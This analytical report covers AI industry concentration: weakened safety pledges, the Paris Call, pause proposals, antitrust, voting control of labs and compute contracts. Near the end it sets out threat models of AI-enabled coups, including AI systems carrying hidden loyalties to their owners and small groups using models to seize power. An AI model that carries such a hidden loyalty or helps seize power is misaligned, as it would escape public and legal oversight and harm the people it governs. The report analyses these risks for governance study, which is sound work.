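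The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have built a durable replacement.

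The formal models predict this kind of retreat when nobody checks an agreement and each company fears being the only one to keep it. The pledges might not have survived even with fewer developers, because a company needs only one serious rival to justify dropping its pledge, and all four would still have had one.

### What became of Inflection's commitments

Of the four absorbed labs that trained large models, only Inflection signed either set of commitments. It signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, two months after nearly all its staff had left for Microsoft, so its new management made the promise. A year and a half later, the company had not published a framework.

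Inflection's record on the White House commitments was also poor. When MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signers in 2024 what they had done in the first year, only Inflection didn't reply. Wang and colleagues found that it passed 11 of 30 tests, or 37 per cent, while none of the other six scored below 66 per cent. There is no score from before the deal, and a lab with seventy employees probably published less than Microsoft or Google even at full strength.

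One of Inflection's 11 passes was for empowering its trust and safety team, and Google was the only other company to earn it. Both passed because of documents describing how such a team reviews products before launch. Such a document can stay on a website after the team has left, so a score based on published policies may entirely miss the effect of a licensing-and-hiring deal.

Inflection broke its promise to publish a framework, but most of its other commitments stopped applying under their own terms. The commitments it signed in 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Neither set applies to a company that sells only fine-tuned versions of older models.

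Inflection's researchers went to Microsoft, which signed the same two sets of commitments as Inflection and published a framework. Amazon and Google also signed both sets and published frameworks, whereas Adept and Character.AI had signed neither. Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments after the first sixteen companies and has a framework too, while Poolside never signed. On paper, each deal moved researchers to a company with at least as many safety commitments as the one they left. This counts only slightly in the deals' favour, because the commitments have done little to restrain anyone.

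### Two smaller arrangements

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for developing advanced AI safely. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports, including some on how to write and carry out a safety framework. All six members have published a safety framework, compared with six of the other fourteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The members scored an average of 74 per cent on the White House commitments, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies.

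These six are the original White House signers without Inflection, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the Forum made its members more careful, whether careful companies signed early and joined the Forum, or whether large companies have more people to write safety documents.

A better comparison looks at the same companies in groups of different sizes. All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored belonged to a much larger consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. They credited all sixteen for joining but found no clear evidence that companies used the consortium to share information about risks. Only seven companies got credit for belonging to a group that did share such information, mostly because they were in the Forum. The same companies, with the same money and staff, apparently shared more in a group of six than in the consortium. The Forum's members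 also had more in common than the consortium's, so size alone may not explain the difference.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and in August both published the results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and gave more wrong answers.

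Two direct competitors let each other look for flaws and published unflattering results, which none of the larger agreements has achieved. Extending this to the whole industry would be hard without an outside tester, because five labs testing one another would need twenty sets of tests instead of two. The companies also gave up little, since the models were already on sale and neither company promised to delay or withdraw anything based on what the other found.

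### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI.

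The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down any model within their control, even during training. They would support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot to their own judgement. The signatories also want companies and governments to warn each other of serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for this would help. The Dutch government's version lists verification as an urgent priority and the Canadian version does not, but neither specifies who would do it.

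Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much of the frontier an agreement covers, because the signatories include companies such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. The table below shows how many leading developers took part in each agreement. The second column uses Simon Willison's March 2024 list of five companies, and the third uses the ten developers that were within eleven months of the best model on 1 September 2026.

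| Agreement | Of the five leaders in March 2024 | Of the ten near the frontier in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 4 | 4 |
| Seoul commitments | 5 | 6 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 3 | 4 |
| Joint testing, 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Paris Call | 3 | 2 |

When the Seoul summit took place, an agreement could still include every company on Willison's list. Of the ten companies near the frontier two and a half years later, the Paris Call covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft would be a third if Epoch AI had scored its recent models.

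This decline is consistent with the theory that more developers make agreement harder, but other things also changed. The American government organized the 2023 commitments but stayed out of the Paris Call. Models became far more capable, which gave the public more reason to demand safeguards and companies more to lose by accepting them. There were only a handful of agreements over three years, so nobody can separate these influences. It is also impossible to tell whether the signatories would have been different if Inflection had remained a frontier developer.

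Of the four Chinese developers among those ten, only Z.ai has joined any of these agreements. China also wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026). The agreements therefore mostly show how Western companies cooperate with each other. A merger between two American labs would make such an agreement slightly simpler to negotiate but would not bring in DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

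Signing the Seoul commitments may also do little to improve a company's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on a scale where a C is 2.0. The four Frontier Model Forum members averaged 2.07. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, which signed the commitments but are not in the Forum, averaged 0.62. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, averaged 0.67. Outside the Forum, then, signers did no better than non-signers, even though signing counted in a company's favour. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation, so regulation may have raised their grades as much as the voluntary commitments raised those of Mistral and xAI.

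### The debate on slowing down

None of these agreements limits how capable a model may become. In 2026 the leading companies began to discuss such a limit. By July Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each endorsement came with heavy conditions. Well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time, on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

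On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

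A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads three words one at a time and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them. Then

perplexity = (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a floor that no developer could go below without showing adequate safeguards. Perplexity has the advantage of giving a single number for any base model, and developers already track it during training.

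Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in the same post that gave the company's figures on training compute. He published Anthropic's results on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop the first phase of training just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model more capable without breaking the agreement.

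Two companies that led every other developer in September exchanged a proposal, an objection and some closely guarded numbers within five days. It's hard to imagine ten companies doing that. But the two have not agreed on a limit, and they disagree about measurement, which having fewer developers would not resolve.

### The legal obstacle

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to slow AI development could well qualify. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

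The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own to support such a claim, and similar interviews by several executives are even weaker evidence. Even so, the lawsuit could discourage developers from slowing down alone in the hope that others follow, because a company that announces such a step now has to consider how the announcement would look in court. In Gan's model, slowing down alone in this way works best when there are few labs.

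If developers did have an agreement, a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, while antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

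Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they fit different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models without restricting anyone's products, which is the kind of joint work Miller thinks existing law allows. An agreement to limit capability would carry much more antitrust risk.

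In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which it put the question to antitrust experts. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges of information they will tolerate. Guidance would be less useful for a real slowdown, because private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers can sue regardless of what regulators advise.

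### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, gives a more detailed version of the US administration's suspicion that the companies want protection from newcomers. Doctorow argues that because customers can easily change chatbots, a developer that has spent billions on a model loses them when a rival releases a better one, and has to spend billions again. An agreement not to compete would free all the companies from this race, but it would be illegal and would leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. On Doctorow's account, the companies can use fear of superintelligence to get the government's permission for such an agreement.

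The leading developers' behaviour fits this account fairly well. They have weakened their promises to pause alone while endorsing a pause that binds everyone, including China. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that slows down too much loses the race to the runner-up. A company that sincerely feared the technology and expected its rivals to carry on without it would therefore act the same way as one that wanted relief from competition, so the companies' conduct doesn't reveal their motive.

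People with no stake in the companies' profits also want them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, criticises the companies for weakening their pledges and wants Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore theirs. A company that pauses alone needs no agreement or antitrust waiver, and its competitors would benefit. So the case for slowing down doesn't depend on a wish to protect the leading companies, though their leaders may not share these critics' reasons.

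Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends more on its terms than on anyone's motives. A ceiling on capability restricts only the developers that have reached it. Moonshot AI and Alibaba were within six months of the best model in September 2026, so they could have caught up during a one-year pause that applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the ceiling applied to everybody, the developers behind could still reach it, and more developers would probably have equally good models.

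The safeguards are a greater threat to newcomers. If a developer had to spend $500 million to prove a model was safe enough to pass a limit, OpenAI could afford it much more easily than Thinking Machines, which has raised a little over $2 billion. The leaders' advantage would grow if they decided among themselves what counted as proof.

Sharing information helps a small group of developers keep a safety agreement, but it also makes them look like a cartel. To check that the other was complying with a limit on capability, OpenAI and Anthropic would each need to know about the other's unreleased models, and antitrust authorities look for competitors that exchange secrets about future products.

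A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself and sending its own inspectors. The companies would not need to share secrets or agree on anything with each other, and they would probably not be accused of conspiring if they were only obeying the law. The number of developers would also matter less, since nobody would have to persuade each of them to join. The Paris Call is a step in this direction because it commits its signatories to safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. But the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, did not sign it.

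## Ownership and contract records: who controls advanced AI

Someone inside each AI developer decides whether to obey a limit on AI, no matter who sets it, and the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of people making that decision. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, there was one fewer company but the same number of people in charge, because Elon Musk already controlled both, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms. When Microsoft hired Inflection's team, the number of companies stayed the same, but a group that had set its own research plans began to answer to Microsoft's chief executive.

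### Who has the final say

In most large companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Whoever controls most of the votes therefore has final authority over the company, even if they rarely use it.

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can win a vote without anyone else's support |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Shareholders, some with ten votes a share | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together |
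| Meta | Shareholders, some with ten votes a share | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | Shareholders, some with ten votes a share | Elon Musk |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote a share | Nobody |
| Amazon | Shareholders, with one vote a share | Nobody |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation | A majority of the foundation's board |
| Anthropic | A trust (four directors) and shareholders (three) | The trustees for most board seats; four of seven founders for most other votes |

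Alphabet, Google's parent company, has about 836 million shares with ten votes each, which make up 6.9 per cent of all its shares but carry 59 per cent of the votes. Google's founders, Page and Brin, own most of them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that Page holds 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, so together they can outvote all other shareholders. Zuckerberg alone held about 61 per cent of Meta's votes in 2025 through similar shares.

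Musk had 85.1 per cent of the votes in SpaceX before it went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk controls those votes, so investors complain that he would have to vote for his own dismissal, Fortune (2026) reports. No one has comparable control of Microsoft or Amazon. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owned roughly 9 per cent of it in 2025. Apart from him, the largest shareholders in both companies are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock.

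The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints OpenAI's entire board. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, but its stake didn't let it choose directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, so the Foundation was not much of an outside check on the company.

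Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three and vote on most other questions, but one special share, held by a company of seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of those votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock doesn't dilute this share, and the founders can give away most of their other shares without losing it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the co-founders can decide how to vote the special share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

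The trust can replace most of Anthropic's directors but has no authority over strategy or daily decisions, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a training run, the trustees would therefore have to act through the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four trustees, who choose their own successors, are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The founders lose their share if the number of them at the company stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's power has no expiry date, so the balance may shift towards the trust over time.

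Concentrated voting power can help or harm safety, because someone whom investors can't dismiss is free to delay a profitable model but also to ignore warnings. Ordinary shareholders would not obviously do better. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, a proposal to make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7 per cent of the votes. Without the ten-vote shares it would have got an estimated 11.5 per cent, and none of the other proposals about AI would have passed either. Almost all of the same outside shareholders wanted equal voting rights.

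Formal control can also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but it had no way to keep the staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Microsoft made that offer four months before its deal with Inflection. A rich company that is willing to hire an entire team weakens any board or trust that might want to restrain the team's leaders, even if it never completes a deal. This effect could matter more for control than the loss of the labs that the deals removed. However, this argument rests on one episode, and OpenAI's employees had other reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares.

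### What changed hands in the 2024 deals

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were private companies and didn't have to disclose who held their voting rights. Their founders ran them, and outside investors owned large stakes. Microsoft and Nvidia already owned shares in Inflection, but there is no public evidence that either could tell its researchers what to build.

The deals changed who had the final say over the teams' work. Inflection's founders could decide on their own lab's next model, but at Microsoft, Satya Nadella could overrule them. Adept's team similarly came under Amazon's management. Character.AI's researchers moved to Google, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin can control together.

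Of the three deals, only Character.AI's moved a team under the ultimate control of one or two people. Microsoft and Amazon have more widely spread ownership than a founder-run startup usually does. Inflection's researchers may therefore have moved to a company that a single person is less able to misuse, but the deal also left one fewer separate organisation that could refuse to cooperate.

Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have a legal duty to weigh the public interest against profit. It kept that status after the deal, but the people who could build advanced models left for a company whose directors have no such duty. Losing the duty probably mattered little, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations too, and at both, the power to appoint directors is a stronger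 safeguard than the duty.

### Control through chips and contracts

A developer's shareholders can't order a training run if the developer lacks the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

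Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the time, a third of what Google owned. The rest ran other Google products or went to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI also assigns ownership informally, since outside investors own part of some data centres and lenders have claims on others. But hardly any plausible correction would change the finding that OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used.

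The US Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined what cloud companies get in return for investing in AI developers. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue. They also had certain rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to be an exclusive supplier, and some could see sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud.

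Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab that must spend three-quarters of the money on that company's servers. The investor gets $3 billion back as revenue and keeps its shares. The lab gets computing power it could not otherwise afford, but it writes its software for that company's chips, which makes switching providers harder. The commission's staff presented such effects on competition as possibilities. They did not show that a cloud company had used its rights to change a decision about safety.

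These terms have since loosened in some ways. The 2025 contract change that allowed Microsoft to build frontier models also let OpenAI buy more of its compute elsewhere. Anthropic now rents compute from several competing companies. When it announced a funding round in May 2026, it said that Amazon was still its main cloud provider and training partner, but that Anthropic had also signed capacity agreements with Google, Broadcom and SpaceX.

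Anthropic's suppliers own a good deal of it, but their class of shares carries a claim on profits and no vote on most matters. Amazon has 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus (cited in Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had bought another $26.0 billion of these shares, roughly 2 per cent of the company. If a supplier sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become voting shares, but the founders' 50.1 per cent stays the same.

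The contracts matter more than the shares. In April 2026 Anthropic committed itself to more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Its October filing listed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Zinner puts its total contractual commitments at about $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so

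revenue over a year at that rate = 4 × $16.8 billion ≈ $67 billion

At that rate, a year's revenue would fall slightly short of the payments due, even before salaries. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from going public, so it is in no danger of missing payments soon. But it owes an average of $5.9 billion a month whether or not it trains anything. It could use idle chips to serve customers or perhaps rent them to others, so a pause in training wouldn't waste the whole amount. Still, a developer with bills this large has a strong reason to keep building models it can sell, even if no supplier asks it to.

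Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. The rights cover such things as when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money towards the rent, and has owned some Anthropic stock since November.

SpaceX is an even odder supplier, because its own models compete with Claude. Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029. That is $15 billion a year, or about 80 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. If the contract allowed it, Musk could damage a rival by cutting off its chips, but SpaceX would lose one of its largest sources of income. The two companies therefore depend on each other, whereas a small lab that rents a few thousand chips has no such leverage over its supplier.

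Nvidia has influence over more developers. It owns part of Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Poolside, all of which use or plan to use its chips. Its stake in Poolside is about 8 per cent at the agreed valuation. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

None of these stakes is known to give Nvidia control of a lab. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can decide who gets them first, and labs that hope for its next investment may not want to offend it. Nvidia sells more chips when more labs compete, so it has a reason to keep weak labs in business and little reason to want any lab to slow down. The main limit on Nvidia's power is that some developers have other chips, such as Google, which gets nearly four-fifths of its compute from chips it designed itself.

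### From few developers to political power

Governments, and those trying to overthrow them, have always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if advanced AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers, a small group that controls them may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

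They describe three ways this could become possible. AI systems could be loyal to the head of a company or government instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others use, such as an army's. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that help in seizing power, such as planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. The number of developers most directly affects exclusive access. If one project is far ahead, its leaders can use abilities that nobody else can match, whereas several projects with similar models can warn the public or help a government defend itself.

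Having fewer developers also means that fewer people have to agree to a misuse of AI. Suppose a misuse would work only if every frontier developer took part or let it happen, and each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is 0.03 per cent with five developers and 4 per cent with two. This calculation overstates the safety of having many developers, because it treats their decisions as independent. The heads of AI companies know each other and face the same government, and a president who can put pressure on one of them can probably put pressure on several.

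Having many developers has an obvious cost, which is that each is another group that might misuse its models or let someone steal them. Whether one fewer is safer depends on how well the others can resist. Let *n* be the number of developers, *p* the small chance that the people in control of any one of them attempt a serious misuse, and *r* the chance that any one rival would stop it. Then

chance of a successful misuse ≈ *n* × *p* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1)

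As the number of developers grows, the first part grows and the last part shrinks. Losing one of *n* developers raises the danger if *r* is above 1 ÷ *n*. With five developers, losing one makes misuse more likely to succeed if each rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of stopping it. The table assumes that *p* is 2 per cent.

| Developers | Each rival stops half of attempts | Each rival stops a tenth of attempts |
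|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6.6% |

Both sides of the argument may therefore be right, but about different dangers. A company that tried to take over a country's government would need time and would meet opposition, and rivals with equally good models could do a lot to prevent it. If somebody used a model to design a virus and released it, competing AI companies could do little to undo the release. Having more developers protects against the first danger but adds to the second. The calculation also assumes that developers are equally capable. A lab a year behind the leaders would be less able to stop them, so losing it would matter less for the balance of power.

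Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which the United States and its allies combine their developers into a single project. This would end racing between Western companies, though China might speed up in response. The paper tentatively concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

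The best argument for a single national project is security. A government could put its best guards and engineers around one project instead of having to secure five labs, and a spy would have fewer places to look for a careless employee. Forethought replies that a single project might also provoke larger and earlier attacks, because rival countries would see it as a threat. A government could also help several companies protect their models without merging them.

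Inspectors could watch one AI project more closely than five, but a single project would probably have close ties to the government that inspected it. If officials planned to misuse the AI, there would be no separate company to object. Independent courts and a legislature could still intervene, so the danger depends on more than the number of projects.

These arguments are strongest when few frontier projects remain, because going from two to one removes the last domestic rival, while going from six to five leaves several. Nobody has data on AI-enabled coups, so the case for taking them seriously rests on how people took power in the past and on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The forecast may be wrong, or the leading companies may build safeguards into their models that block orders to help with a coup, including orders from their own executives. Relying on those safeguards alone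 seems unwise at a company whose founder can dismiss the entire board.

### Open-weight models as a check

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever its developer decides. If a leading company refused to serve its critics, or secretly trained its models to favour its owner, people could switch to a model the company doesn't control. Researchers can also study the weights directly, although finding a deliberately hidden loyalty in them would be difficult.

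The protection comes with a delay, which Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity. That may be short enough for a newspaper or a small country to defend itself against ordinary criminals, who also have to use older models or get past a company's safeguards. The protection is weaker against people inside a leading lab, who can use models the lab hasn't released yet. The delay matters most when models are improving quickly.

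Open weights loosen control over models much more than control over compute, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and five companies own most of them. A newspaper can rent enough chips for its own use, but someone trying to match a frontier developer's millions of AI workers would need a hyperscaler's cooperation.

The supply of new open-weight models is another weakness. Most of the best ones come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them at any time, by choice or on their government's orders. A country that relied on these models as a check on American companies would depend on a small group of decision-makers it doesn't control. If publication stopped, existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

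Nobody can recall an open-weight model after discovering that it is dangerous. People who download one can train away its safeguards, so releasing it adds far more actors to the calculation above than a new company would. Widely available models probably help defenders against attempts to seize power, but probably not against biological weapons, where a lag of 6 or 7 months only postpones the problem. Developers might keep part of the benefit by releasing some abilities and withholding others, if they can separate them.

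### How much the deals contributed

Licensing-and-hiring deals account for very little of the concentration of votes. Google has had its ten-vote shares since it went public in 2004, and Zuckerberg's control of Meta also long predates the deals. The deals did not create OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust and founders' share either. No buyer's shareholders gained or lost voting power when their company hired a startup's researchers.

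The deals explain even less of the concentration of compute. Epoch's figures show that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 22,000-chip cluster that Inflection once planned would have been 0.1 per cent of that. The hyperscalers got their share by spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Ordinary investments and cloud contracts have tied leading developers to large companies far more than licensing-and-hiring deals have. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, which never made such a deal. Poolside's is the only licensing-and-hiring deal that itself brought an investment from a chip supplier, and Poolside was not a frontier developer at the time.

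The deals reduced the number of groups that could make their own decisions about advanced models by one or two. This matters somewhat to the argument about political power, but it would matter more if Inflection had been one of two leaders rather than one of several followers. A ban on the deals could have made the remaining labs more dependent, since Inflection would probably have had to rely on Microsoft or Nvidia for chips.
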